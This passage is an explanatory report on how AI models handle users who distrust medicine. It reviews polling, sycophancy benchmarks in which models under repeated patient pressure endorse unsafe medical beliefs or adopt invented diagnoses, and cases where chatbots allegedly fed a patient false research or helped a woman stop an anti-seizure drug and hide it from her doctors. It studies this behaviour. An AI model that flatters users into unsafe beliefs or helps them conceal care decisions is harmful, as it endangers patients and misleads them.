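# How an AI assistant should counsel users who distrust mainstream medicine

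## Who these users are and what a good answer must achieve

Distrust of medicine is the expectation that medical professionals or institutions will be incompetent or dishonest, or will act against one's interests. In research questionnaires it is often called "medical mistrust". People who feel this way can now take their medical questions to AI assistants, or chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The assistant then has to deal with both the illness or vaccine and the user's view of the people who would normally give advice about it.

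These users distrust mainstream medicine for different reasons. A parent refuses vaccines for a healthy child out of anger at health agencies. A woman with pelvic pain has been told by five doctors over eight years that her tests are normal, and she doubts a sixth would listen. A Black man in Alabama turns down a clinical trial because the US Public Health Service watched hundreds of Black men in his state go without treatment for syphilis from 1932 to 1972. A man with a treatable cancer wants herbs instead of chemotherapy, which he regards as a business.

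A stock answer for "distrustful users" would suit few of these four. The woman may well be right that her doctors missed something, and her distrust could help her if it leads her to find a better one. The cancer patient has little time, since a tumour that surgeons can remove this month may be inoperable in a year. The parent is the only one deciding for somebody else.

### How common distrust is, and how many people ask chatbots

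Most of the recent polling comes from the United States, where fairly few people distrust their own doctor but many distrust health agencies. In the summer of 2026 KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that 86% of adults trusted their own doctor at least "a fair amount" to give them reliable health information. Only 51% said the same of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which publishes the childhood vaccine schedule, and the same share trusted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,904 adults that August, and Medical Economics' *The trust gap between physicians and federal health agencies has doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 87% had confidence in their own clinician, compared with 59% to 61% for the three federal agencies in the survey. KFF also found that only 21% of adults trust drug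 companies to act in the public's best interest.

Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed adults in all 50 states and found that the share with a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, to 40.1% in January 2024. KFF's 86% isn't directly comparable. KFF asks about a person's own doctor, whom people can trust even if they think poorly of the profession, and it also counts "a fair amount" of trust. Perlis's team asked about physicians and hospitals in general and counted only the top answer.

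Trust in the CDC fell over the same years and is still falling. KFF found that trust in the agency was 85% in 2020, and that by early 2026 fewer than half of adults trusted it on vaccines. The latest decline came largely from Democrats. In a de Beaumont Foundation poll, trust in the CDC's recommendations fell among Democrats from 92% in 2025 to 34% in 2026. The size of that drop is doubtful. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg center, pointed out in PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* that the pollsters had asked two openly political questions first, which makes partisan answers more likely. KFF's summer figure for Democrats was 58%.

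The direction of a user's distrust matters for an assistant. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) describes how federal policy has moved towards fewer routine childhood vaccines, so a user who writes "I don't trust the CDC" may think the agency pushes too many vaccines or now recommends too few.

About a third of US adults ask chatbots about health. KFF found that 32% had done so in the past year, compared with 80% who had sought advice from doctors and 68% who had used a search engine. The survey of 1,343 adults ran from 24 February to 2 March 2026, according to the polling firm SSRS. In a newer Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, conducted in late June, 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). Pew and KFF asked different questions, so the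 two-point difference is not evidence of growth.

Two of the purposes on Pew's list seem especially relevant to people wary of doctors. Eighteen percent of adults use chatbots for health matters they are uncomfortable talking about, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. But the typical user is not cut off from medicine. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, and that 44% of adults under 30 do, compared with 17% of those 65 and over.

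KFF found that most people (58%) who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. But 14% of recent users told Gallup that an AI's answers had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days, which Gallup projects to about 14 million adults. None of these figures measures how many people both distrust medicine and consult a chatbot about it, though KFF (2026) has linked frequent use of AI for health to belief in vaccine myths.

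### One parent's message

The hardest users to help distrust even the source that nearly everyone else trusts. Suppose a parent writes to an assistant:

> The CDC lied to us about Covid and my pediatrician gets bonuses for shots. I'm not giving my one-year-old the MMR. Tell me I'm right.

The MMR vaccine is a single injection against measles, mumps and rubella. It contains live, weakened viruses that provoke an immune response without causing the diseases in healthy children. American doctors have long given the first dose at 12 to 15 months and the second at four to six years, so this parent is writing just as the first dose is due. One dose protects about 93% of recipients against measles, and two doses protect about 97%. ABC News' *Why the MMR vaccine is given as one shot* (2026) notes that the vaccine has been available since 1971, and decades of research have shown it to be safe and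 effective.

Official advice about the combined vaccine has become confusing. In August 2026 President Trump signed an executive order recommending three separate shots instead, and doctors told ABC News that splitting it could lead to missed vaccines. Earlier in the year a federal judge had blocked changes to the federal childhood schedule. By early March, KFF reports, 29 states and Washington, D.C. had announced that they would no longer fully follow the CDC's new schedule. An assistant that tells a parent to follow the official guidance would have to specify which guidance it means. Childhood vaccination rates are falling and measles has returned on a large scale, according to KFF.

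Most parents vaccinate their children. About one in six told KFF that they had skipped or delayed a childhood vaccine, not counting flu and Covid shots. Parents trust pediatricians on vaccines more than any other source. If the line about bonuses means what it seems to mean, this parent belongs to the smaller group who skip or delay vaccines and also distrust pediatricians, so the usual advice to ask the pediatrician will not help much.

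The message's opening sentence makes two institutional claims, which are claims about how an institution or the people in it behaved. The parent makes no medical claims, which are claims about a disease or a treatment, such as "this vaccine causes autism". KFF (2026) found in June that 66% of adults had heard the false claim that science has proven a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, so an assistant might suspect that this fear lies behind the refusal, but it would only be guessing. "Tell me I'm right" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the CDC, the pediatrician or the vaccine, and a plain yes would cover all three.

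### Distrust, hesitancy, mirroring and empathy

Some distrust is warranted by the record of the person or institution concerned. The government's record gives the man in Alabama good reason to be wary of its research. That reason may not extend to the particular trial on offer today, because warranted distrust of one institution can be mistaken when applied to another.

Distrust is an expectation about people, whereas vaccine hesitancy means delaying or refusing an available vaccine, or being undecided about it. A parent who puts off the MMR until the child is three is hesitant, even if they trust doctors. Distrust and hesitancy often occur together, but polls show that they don't always. Only about a fifth of adults trust drug companies to act in the public's interest, yet most parents keep their children up to date on the vaccines those companies make. KFF (2026) found in October that about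 half of parents wrongly think it is healthier to spread out a child's shots, although confidence in many of the older childhood vaccines was high. A parent can delay a shot for that reason without distrusting anyone.

The main danger on the assistant's side is sycophancy, the tendency to shift answers towards what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. Training that rewards answers people like can produce it. An assistant is being sycophantic if it gives one user a correct account of a diet, then tells another that the same diet is "a great plan" for curing diabetes. A United Nations scientific panel warned in 2026, in a report that KFF summarises, that highly agreeable AI systems can validate a user's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are accurate.

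Mirroring is the form of sycophancy in which an assistant adopts the user's distrust of institutions as its own view. It is easy to confuse with empathy, since both sound warm. Telling the woman with pelvic pain that "Eight years without an answer would wear anyone down" is empathy, because it is a true statement about her experience. "Doctors don't listen to women, so you're right to stay away from them" is mirroring. It generalizes from her experience to all doctors and then gives medical advice on that basis. One check is whether the assistant would say the same thing about doctors to a user who trusts them. If it would, and the statement is accurate, the statement is ordinary candour, even when it is unflattering to medicine.

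### Flattering and alienating

An assistant can fail the parent by flattering them. It endorses their decision about the MMR vaccine, or echoes their anger at the CDC so fully that it implies endorsement, and the child goes unprotected during a measles resurgence.

It can also fail by alienating the parent, even if every correction in it is true. This is called backlash, and it covers several reactions. Backfire means that a correction strengthens a person's belief in the false claim, as when someone reads that the flu shot cannot cause flu and becomes more certain that it does. Reactance is the anger and counter-arguing that occur when people feel their freedom to choose is threatened. For example, a patient who hears "you have to take this pill" may start listing reasons not to. Backlash can also mean a weaker intention to get care, or closing the chat. Each reaction needs its own evidence,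 so a study that finds no backfire has not ruled out the others.

The two failures are separate problems, because how accurate an answer is and how it treats the person can vary independently. An assistant can therefore hold firm on the facts and still be very flexible about tone, the order in which it raises things and whose concerns come first. If it instead splits the difference and calls the MMR vaccine "a bit risky", it has said something false and may still annoy the parent. Motivational interviewing (MI), a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of supplying arguments, relies on this separation between facts and approach. An MI counsellor might ask a smoker what would be better about life without cigarettes, and leave the lung cancer figures aside until the smoker wants them.

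### Four tests of a good answer

A good answer is as accurate about health institutions as it is about medicine. Denying a health agency's real failure is an error, just as endorsing a vaccine myth is.

A good answer keeps the person safe, along with anyone who depends on them. An accurate answer can still fail to do this. An assistant could correctly tell a cancer patient who takes St John's wort that no herb has been shown to cure his tumour, but not mention that this one lowers the blood levels of some chemotherapy drugs. If he later accepts chemotherapy and keeps taking the herb, the omission could hurt him.

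A good answer leaves the decision with the user. The assistant should say plainly which way the evidence points, but it does not threaten, trick or withhold information to get its way. This standard is harder to defend in the parent's case, where the parent's choice arguably deserves less respect because the one-year-old bears the risk and has no say. But the child's protection depends on what the parent does after the conversation, so pressure is worth considering only if it works better than respect.

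Finally, a good answer leaves the user willing to come back. People seldom change their minds about medical decisions in one conversation, and a parent who refuses the MMR at 12 months can still accept it at 15 months. This is the easiest of the four tests to abuse, because companies have commercial reasons to want returning users and flattery also brings users back. A return visit counts in an answer's favour only if the answer passes the other three tests.

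Checking any of this takes measurement, and a few measures recur in the research. The numbers in these examples are invented.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | What people say they will do | 60 of 100 parents say they will book the MMR |
| Uptake | The share who actually get the vaccine or treatment | 45 of those 100 children have had it three months later |
| Unsafe agreement rate | The share of a model's answers that endorse a medically unsafe belief held by the user | 12 of 200 answers agree that a diabetic can stop insulin: 6% |
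| Cohen's d | The difference between two groups in units of standard deviation; about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large | Average trust scores differ by 4 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 20: d = 0.2 |
| Risk ratio | The chance of an outcome in one group divided by the chance in another; 1 means no difference | 55% vaccinate after counselling and 50% without it: 1.1 |

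## Whether chatbots that agree with distrustful users worsen health

Chatbots that agree with distrustful users probably worsen some people's health, though the evidence is indirect. For this to happen, the model must give way to a false belief, the user must become surer of that belief as a result and then change their care, and the missed care must be something that would have helped. Researchers have good evidence that models give way under pressure and that refusing effective treatment does harm. The evidence for the steps in between is weaker, and comes mostly from one set of experiments on quarrels between people, one mathematical model and two deaths.

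Fewer people remain at each step of a chain like this. If each of the four steps happened in 30% of cases (an invented figure), about 0.8% of users would come to harm (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But the steps probably aren't independent. The users who argue longest with an assistant may well be the readiest to refuse treatment, which would make the total harm larger than this estimate and concentrate it in a small group. About a third of US adults ask chatbots about health, so even a small share of the distrustful ones could be a lot of people.

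### Models give way when users push

Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, wrote 600 conversations in which a patient tries to get a model to accept an unsafe medical belief. Each has five patient messages, written in advance, so the patient keeps pushing no matter what the model answers. A physician checked the expected safe answer for every case. Joy and Farhan then ran 20 models through all the conversations under four sets of instructions, which produced 240,000 answers, and had another model grade each answer as safe, unsafe or ambiguous.

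| Patient's message | Answers that agree with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|
| 1. Asks about the belief, without pressure | 5.9% |
| 2. Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3. Cites friends and family | 39.0% |
| 4. Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5. Demands agreement and calls further caution evasive | 75.7% |

Most of the rise in unsafe answers came at the second message, when the patient had done little more than object. The rate fell at the third message, but this was not much of an improvement because 46.3% of answers there were ambiguous. In one case, the patient wants to take two products that both contain acetaminophen (paracetamol), which risks an overdose. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, had instructions not to be sycophantic. It gave safe answers to the first three messages but agreed once the patient cited outside evidence.

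The table's figures pool all four sets of instructions, two of which warned the models against sycophancy. Without those warnings, the models would do somewhat worse than the table shows. With a plain prompt, unsafe agreement averaged 58.0% over the five messages, compared with about 50% across all four sets.

The table may also overstate the danger to an ordinary user. Most of the 20 models are small or freely downloadable, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and few people get medical advice from them directly. Joy and Farhan found that the share of unsafe answers ranged from 21.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini to 67.9% for the smallest Gemma, though even GPT-5.4-Mini agreed with the patient at least once in half of its conversations. The grading was strict, since an answer full of sensible caveats still counted as unsafe if it supported the belief. The grader, Qwen3-32B, was also one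 of the 20 models. Two people who checked its grades largely agreed with them, but they looked at only 100 conversations with a single model.

The patients in MedPRESS are insistent but not necessarily distrustful. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) simulates a patient closer to the woman whose doctors found nothing in eight years. The study gave nine models 1,391 written cases with known diagnoses. After the model listed its five most likely diagnoses, the simulated patient insisted on a different one for three turns without adding any new symptoms. On average, the models ended up ranking the patient's wrong diagnosis first in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was close to the right one.

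One simulated patient claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of being dismissed by doctors. The models adopted this patient's diagnosis in 43.0% of conversations. The other three patients who named a diagnosis cited things they had read online, feared the real diagnosis, or quoted another AI. The models adopted their diagnoses in 12.6% to 21.9% of conversations on average.

A model may have good reason to shift somewhat towards a dismissed patient's view. If several doctors have found nothing, the common explanations are less likely, and a careful clinician would consider more diagnoses. But considering more diagnoses is different from ranking the patient's own suggestion first, which some models did with diseases that don't exist. Gemma-3-27B adopted an invented condition in half of the conversations in which a patient proposed one.

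The consumer models that Manoranjan and colleagues tested did much better. These were Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then the free models in the Claude and ChatGPT apps. When the patient's diagnosis was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted an invented disease, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of cases. When the patient had a history of being dismissed, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the patient's diagnosis 9.3% of the time.

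These rates leave out cases where a model under pressure dropped its first diagnosis for a third one that nobody had proposed. This happened often, and it also serves the patient badly if the first diagnosis was correct. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close alternative, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29.5%. Each lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on exam-style cases.

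Neither study tested the most capable paid models or anything released since, and Manoranjan's team switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. The OpenAI and Anthropic products were the most resistant in the two tests, so today's leading assistants probably give way less often than the averages in these studies, though how much less is unknown.

Staff of the vaccine maker Pfizer found that chatbots refuted common vaccine myths, but they tested only first answers, so the result may not contradict the evidence above. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026) took 11 myths from a list by Germany's public health institute and put each one to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They asked once politely and once by demanding evidence for the myth as if it were expert consensus. Two medical raters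 judged that all 66 answers refuted the myth. Pfizer has an obvious interest in the subject, but the ratings are public and the result is plausible. It also fits MedPRESS, where few first answers agreed with the unsafe belief. With only 66 answers, the test could easily have missed a true failure rate of about 4%.

The same models can perform quite differently once the user argues. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian et al., 2026) put three rounds of pressure on models that had answered medical questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4, which refuted every myth in the Pfizer test, kept only 63% of its correct answers to the end, while Gemini 2.5 Flash kept more than 85%. The kind of pressure also mattered. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, abandoned 16% of its correct answers when the user kept asking it to check, 63% when the user offered plausible but wrong physiological arguments, and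 96% when a simulated chief of medicine overruled it. Few distrustful users pose as a chief of medicine, but a well-read one might well make physiological arguments like these.

How often models give way depends heavily on the test. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials on five models in *Why LLMs Give In* and found far lower rates. The models endorsed a false claim in 2.5% of cases when it was part of the first question, and switched to it in 7.0% when the user raised it to challenge a correct answer. Two of the models also appear in MedPRESS. GPT-OSS-120B gave in to 0.4% of challenges in *Why LLMs Give In*, while 34.9% of its answers in MedPRESS were unsafe. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures are 9.5% and 65.4%.

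At least part of the gap comes from differences in the measures. Ping's simulated user challenges the model once, on factual questions taken from US government health websites. The MedPRESS patient presses the model four times and usually wants permission to do something. Ping and colleagues also found that the result depended more on the choice of question than on the choice of model.

The two studies also found different effects from citing evidence. In MedPRESS, unsafe agreement rose sharply when the patient cited an article. In Ping's trials, models gave in less often when an earlier answer was challenged with several made-up sources (5.7%) than with none (8.7%), apparently because they examined the sources more closely. The MedPRESS article always comes after three other messages, so the rise may be due mostly to accumulated pressure rather than the article.

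Models that can give the right answer seem to drop it more often as a user keeps pushing. The 75.7% from MedPRESS isn't an estimate of how likely a chatbot is to agree with a real user.

None of these tests covers a message like the one from the parent refusing the MMR vaccine, which made claims only about institutions. An assistant could state the facts about measles correctly, agree that nobody at the CDC can be trusted, and still score perfectly on every benchmark above. These studies didn't measure this kind of mirroring, so they don't show whether it is more or less common than agreement with unsafe medical claims.

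### Agreement makes people surer they are right

The best evidence on how a chatbot's agreement affects people comes from research on personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

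They then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two, 1,605 people imagined themselves as the person in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model that was either agreeable or candid.

In the imagined disputes, people who got agreement felt more "in the right", by 62% and 43%, and were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28% and 21%. In the live chats, which come closest to what a real user does, these effects were smaller, at 25% and 10% respectively. Participants nonetheless trusted the agreeable model more and were more inclined to use it again.

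Cheng and colleagues found that taking people's side affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, but using a warm, human tone instead of a neutral one made no significant difference. An assistant can therefore probably be kind to the woman with pelvic pain without making her more confident in a mistaken belief, as long as it doesn't endorse that belief. They also found that agreement had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. That could matter for someone who thinks doctors are in the pay of drug companies and sees the chatbot as a neutral outsider, though the experiments didn't recruit such people.

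It is uncertain whether the results carry over to medicine. Many distrustful users describe a personal conflict in which a doctor brushed them off, and they want to hear that they were right to walk out. Cheng's findings seem likely to apply to that part of the conversation. A belief about a vaccine is different because people can look up relevant facts, which they can't do for a quarrel with a sister. Someone already certain that the MMR vaccine causes autism also can't become much more certain.

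When KFF asked about four false vaccine claims in May 2026, at least half of adults called each one only "probably true" or "probably false". If a chatbot's agreement does shift medical beliefs, these undecided adults may shift more than committed opponents of vaccination.

Everyone in the live experiment talked to either the agreeable model or the candid one, so part of the 25% gap may come from the candid model making people less sure of themselves. That would count in favour of candour, but it would also mean that the harm from agreement is smaller than the full gap.

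*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra et al., 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how agreement could mislead even a careful thinker. The simulated user weighs each new piece of evidence exactly as probability theory requires. In every round, the user reveals which way they lean, and a sycophantic chatbot passes on whichever available evidence best supports that leaning. This makes the user more confident, and the cycle repeats. In the simulations, users could still become increasingly confident in a false belief when the chatbot was allowed to report only true information, and also when they knew it might be flattering them.

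A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a user is at even odds, 1 to 1, on whether a vaccine causes some illness, and leans towards yes when asking about it. The assistant finds five reports. Every one is genuine, and each is twice as likely to turn up if the vaccine causes the illness as if it doesn't. A user who takes them for a fair sample multiplies the odds by two, five times over:

1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

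The user now puts the odds that the vaccine is harmful at 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. But the assistant picked the five alarming reports from a large set that also contained reports pointing the other way. A set that size would include five alarming reports whether or not the vaccine was harmful, so they are almost no evidence of harm. The user should have stayed near 50%, but misjudged how the assistant had chosen the reports.

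In this example, it helps if the user is suspicious of the assistant. Suppose a fairly drawn report points to harm two times in three if the vaccine is harmful, and one time in three if it isn't. After the same five reports, a user who sees a 10% chance that the assistant is hand-picking ends up about 68% sure the vaccine is harmful, and one who puts that chance at 50% ends up 53% sure. Someone who suspects the CDC of selecting its evidence but never suspects the chatbot ends up 97% sure. Telling users to be wary may not be enough. Manoranjan and colleagues cite an experiment in which warnings about sycophancy changed what people thought of an AI but not how much it influenced them.

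Chandra's model proves that the spiral is possible. It can't show how often real people go through one, because real people forget things, get bored, ask relatives, or close the app.

### From a changed belief to changed care

The weakest part of the case is the evidence that a chatbot's agreement changes what people do about their health. Mistaken beliefs and missed care are correlated. KFF found that 57% of parents who skip or delay vaccines believed or leaned towards believing the myth that the MMR vaccine causes autism, compared with 30% of parents who keep their children up to date. But a parent who skipped a vaccine for another reason may adopt the myth afterwards to justify it. Some trials of vaccine chatbots have shown that talking to one can strengthen people's intentions to vaccinate, so it is at least plausible that a chatbot can also weaken them. Gallup's polling showed that some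 users report skipping a medical visit because of an AI's answers, though some of those visits will have been unnecessary.

The best-documented individual case is that of Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle who died at about 75 in December 2025. According to *He warned about the dangers of AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, Riley had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer that often progresses slowly. In August 2024 the oncologist Eddie Marzbani told him it was time to start treatment. Riley liked Marzbani, but decades with an illness that no doctor could explain had left him sceptical of medicine, and he asked for time to think.

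Riley came back convinced that his cancer had turned into a rare and aggressive form called Richter's transformation, and that the proposed drugs would make it worse. Marzbani saw no sign of this in Riley's blood tests or scans. Riley had been asking several AI tools questions, chiefly Perplexity, a search engine that answers in prose with citations, and he sent Marzbani a report it had produced. His son Ben sent the same report to two of the researchers it cited. One of them, David Bond, found the summary of his work unrecognisable and thought some percentages had been made up. Both researchers urged Riley to follow his oncologist's advice.

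He resisted treatment until his health was failing. By then he was too frail to tolerate much of it, and he asked for a break after a few infusions. Leukaemia was one of the official causes of death.

These facts aren't in serious dispute, but the cause is harder to establish. The father's distrust began decades before the chatbot existed. In his essay *The role of AI in the death of my father* (AI Incident Database copy, 2026), Ben Riley writes, "I don't think AI killed my father." He thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that without AI his father would have found other research to support his reluctance. But he also believes that AI probably hastened the decline and added to the pain, and he will "forever wonder" whether his own efforts came too late.

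It is also unclear how much sycophancy contributed, because the accounts by the family and the New York Times do not establish whether Riley or Perplexity first suggested Richter's transformation. Manoranjan and colleagues open their paper with the case as an example of sycophancy, but if the idea came from Perplexity, an assistant with no tendency to flatter could have done the same harm by misreading the research. Riley was better equipped than most users, with scientific training and a habit of reading the papers behind the answers, yet he kept believing the false report when his oncologist and his son disputed it.

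The other case is before a court. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, had epilepsy and died in February 2026. The county medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to the family's law firm, as cited in Colliander's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (2026). Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week on ChatGPT in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026).

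On 27 October 2026 her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for stopping her anti-seizure drug, lamotrigine, which in their view amounts to practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The complaint says her daily dose went from 400 milligrams to zero. The parents also allege that the chatbot helped her hide this from her doctors, Colliander writes. No court has yet tested the claim that stopping the drug contributed to her death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

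The claim is medically plausible. Poorly controlled seizures are the main known risk factor for this kind of death, and people who stop anti-seizure drugs are more likely to have seizures. But people who take their drugs as prescribed also die this way, so the medical examiner's finding doesn't show that the taper killed Wan. If the allegations are true, her case shows that a chatbot can help someone leave treatment, but it may have little to do with distrust, because it isn't clear that she distrusted medicine.

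Two deaths can show that such harm is possible, but not how often it happens. Newspapers are also unlikely to report cases in which a chatbot persuaded a patient to see a doctor.

### What refused care costs

The clearest numbers come from cancer. *Use of Alternative Medicine for Cancer and Its Impact on Survival* (Johnson et al., 2018) used a large American cancer registry to compare 281 people who chose alternative medicine with 560 matched patients who had standard treatment. All had breast, prostate, lung or colorectal cancer that had not spread to distant organs. The alternative group had no surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy or hormone treatment. After five years, 55% of them were alive, compared with 78% of the standard group. Over the whole study, the alternative group died at 2.5 times the rate of the standard group.

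The difference in death rates depended on the type of cancer. Women with breast cancer who chose alternative medicine died at more than five times the rate of those who had standard treatment. For prostate cancer, which often grows slowly, there was no significant difference over the period studied.

*Complementary Medicine, Refusal of Conventional Cancer Therapy, and Survival Among Patients With Curable Cancers* (2018), a companion study by Johnson's team, compared 258 patients who used unproven remedies alongside at least one standard treatment with matched patients who did not use such remedies. The patients who used the remedies died at about twice the rate. Among them, 34% refused chemotherapy, compared with 3% of the matched group, and 53% refused radiotherapy, compared with 2%. Once the researchers took refusals and delays into account, the difference in survival was no longer statistically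 significant. Most of the danger therefore seems to come from what these patients refused, and little of it from the remedies themselves. An assistant talking to the man from the opening examples who wants herbs instead of chemotherapy should probably spend more of the conversation on his refusal of chemotherapy than on the herbs.

These studies are observational, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. People who reject surgery may also miss check-ups or report a relapse late. Other biases would narrow the gap. The people who chose alternative medicine tended to be younger and better off, which should have helped them. The registry also recorded only the first course of treatment, so anyone who gave up on herbs after a year and had surgery still counted in the alternative group. Randomised trials have shown that many standard cancer treatments prolong life,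 so the conclusion doesn't rest on the registry alone.

General distrust predicts health much less well than refusal of a specific treatment does. Johanna Birkhäuer and colleagues (2017), in *Trust in the health care professional and health outcome*, combined 47 studies and found a modest correlation of 0.24 (1 would be perfect) between patients' trust in their clinician and their health. The correlation came almost entirely from outcomes that patients rated themselves, such as satisfaction and quality of life. For objective measures it was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

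Even the modest link between trust and health may arise because people who recover well have reason to trust whoever treated them. Birkhäuer's studies were about trust in individual clinicians, so they don't show how distrust of the CDC or drug companies affects health. A sensible reading is that distrust harms people mainly through particular decisions, such as refusing an operation or a vaccine, and that someone who despises the drug industry but takes their insulin avoids that harm.

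### Population data and the missing experiment

Polling shows a possible sign that agreeable chatbots are doing widespread harm. In May 2026, KFF asked 2,480 adults whether MMR vaccines had been proven to cause autism. Among those who used AI chatbots for health information at least weekly, 35% thought this was definitely or probably true, compared with 20% of those who never did. The pattern was similar for most of the other vaccine myths in the poll, and it remained after KFF controlled for factors including age, race and ethnicity, education, partisanship and insurance.

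That list of controls doesn't include distrust of medicine, which is the most obvious alternative explanation. People who already doubt their doctors have more reason to ask a chatbot, and they were more likely to believe the myth to begin with. KFF's figures lend this some support, since 39% of adults without a health provider they trust believed the myth, compared with 24% of those with one. But having a trusted provider can't explain the whole gap between weekly users and people who never use chatbots, because even if every non-user had one, their rate of 20% would still be below the 24% among all people with a trusted provider. The rest of the gap could come from the chatbots or from a broader habit of looking for health advice outside the clinic.

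KFF found that 37% of weekly users of social media for health information believed the myth, compared with 16% of people who never used it, a larger gap than the one for AI. Many people presumably use both. Social media is full of posts asserting the myth, whereas every chatbot answer in the Pfizer test refuted the myths put to it. If chatbots were causing the belief, it would have to be in longer conversations or with weaker models than the ones Reis and colleagues tested. Selection seems the likelier explanation for most of the AI gap, though one poll taken at a single time can't establish the cause.

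A randomised trial could separate the two by assigning people who distrust medicine to an assistant that agrees with them or to one that corrects them, then tracking what care they get. None of the studies described here did this. In July 2026, Reis and colleagues still called it an open question whether even accurate chatbot answers affect vaccination decisions.

An ethics board would be unlikely to approve the simplest version of this trial, because half of the participants would talk to a chatbot that encourages them to refuse useful care. Cheng's team could randomise agreement because the worst likely outcome was that someone would not apologise. A more acceptable trial would compare a candid assistant with an unmodified commercial one. To detect a fall in vaccine uptake from 50% to 45%, researchers would need roughly 1,600 parents in each group, and they would have to check vaccination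 records months later instead of asking parents at the end of the chat.

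## Finding out what the distrust rests on

An assistant needs to know why a user distrusts medicine before it can tell what to concede or correct, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. The complaint often doesn't reveal the reason. Suppose two people are refusing to take statins, which lower cholesterol, and both write, "It's all about money." One had severe muscle pain on a statin, and his doctor told him to keep taking it. The other has never taken one, but read that a drug company paid for her doctor's conference trip.

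The man needs to hear that statins can occasionally damage muscle, that a blood test can check for this, and that a different dose or drug may suit him better. The woman wants to know who profits from her prescription, and learning that most statins are now cheap generics may help her. Swapping the two replies would leave both accurate, but neither would help much.

### Where distrust comes from

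*Attitude roots and jiu jitsu persuasion* (2017), by Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding of the University of Queensland, distinguishes people's stated objections to a scientific finding from the "attitude roots" that sustain them. A summary by Martin, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida, lists six roots: worldviews such as a dislike of regulation, conspiracy thinking, vested interest, the wish to be seen as a certain kind of person, loyalty to a group, and fears and phobias. Vested interest here means the person's own stake, as when a smoker looks for reasons to doubt the research on smoking. It doesn't refer to a suspicion that doctors are motivated by money.

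Hornsey and Fielding recommend "jiu jitsu persuasion", which means fitting the message to the reason behind the distrust instead of arguing against that reason. For example, someone who dreads needles might be persuaded by hearing that vaccinated people are less likely to need injections and other procedures for an illness later. Martin puts the share of people with a phobia of blood, injections and injuries at 4.9%.

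Angelo Fasce and colleagues later built a classification of 11 roots from 2,414 arguments against vaccines. *Psychological profiles of anti-vaccination argument endorsement* (Holford, Fasce and colleagues, 2023) describes it. One root is distrust of the people who supply information about vaccines, on the grounds that they are ignorant or have something to gain. The classification separates this from conspiracy thinking, which assumes a secret plot. For example, a user who thinks a drug company plays down side effects to protect its sales is expressing distrust, while one who thinks companies and governments invented the disease is describing a conspiracy.

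Neither list has an obvious place for the woman whose five doctors found nothing wrong. Both consist of causes in a person's psychology or values, but her distrust comes from something that happened to her. The man in Alabama who turns down a clinical trial doesn't fit well either. An assistant that relied only on attitude roots might treat their distrust as a bias to work around, when it may be a reasonable conclusion from bad treatment.

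The roots are more useful for showing when facts won't be enough. Holford, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *Difficulties faced by physicians from four European countries in rebutting antivaccination arguments*, asked 2,718 physicians how hard they would find it to answer 33 arguments. The physicians expected the least trouble with mistaken ideas about risk, and the most with religious objections and resistance to being told what to do. An assistant that mainly supplies information would probably have the same difficulty.

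### What the questionnaires measure

| Scale | What it measures | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Group-Based Medical Mistrust Scale | Belief that medicine treats one's own ethnic group badly | "People of my ethnic group should be suspicious of modern medicine" |
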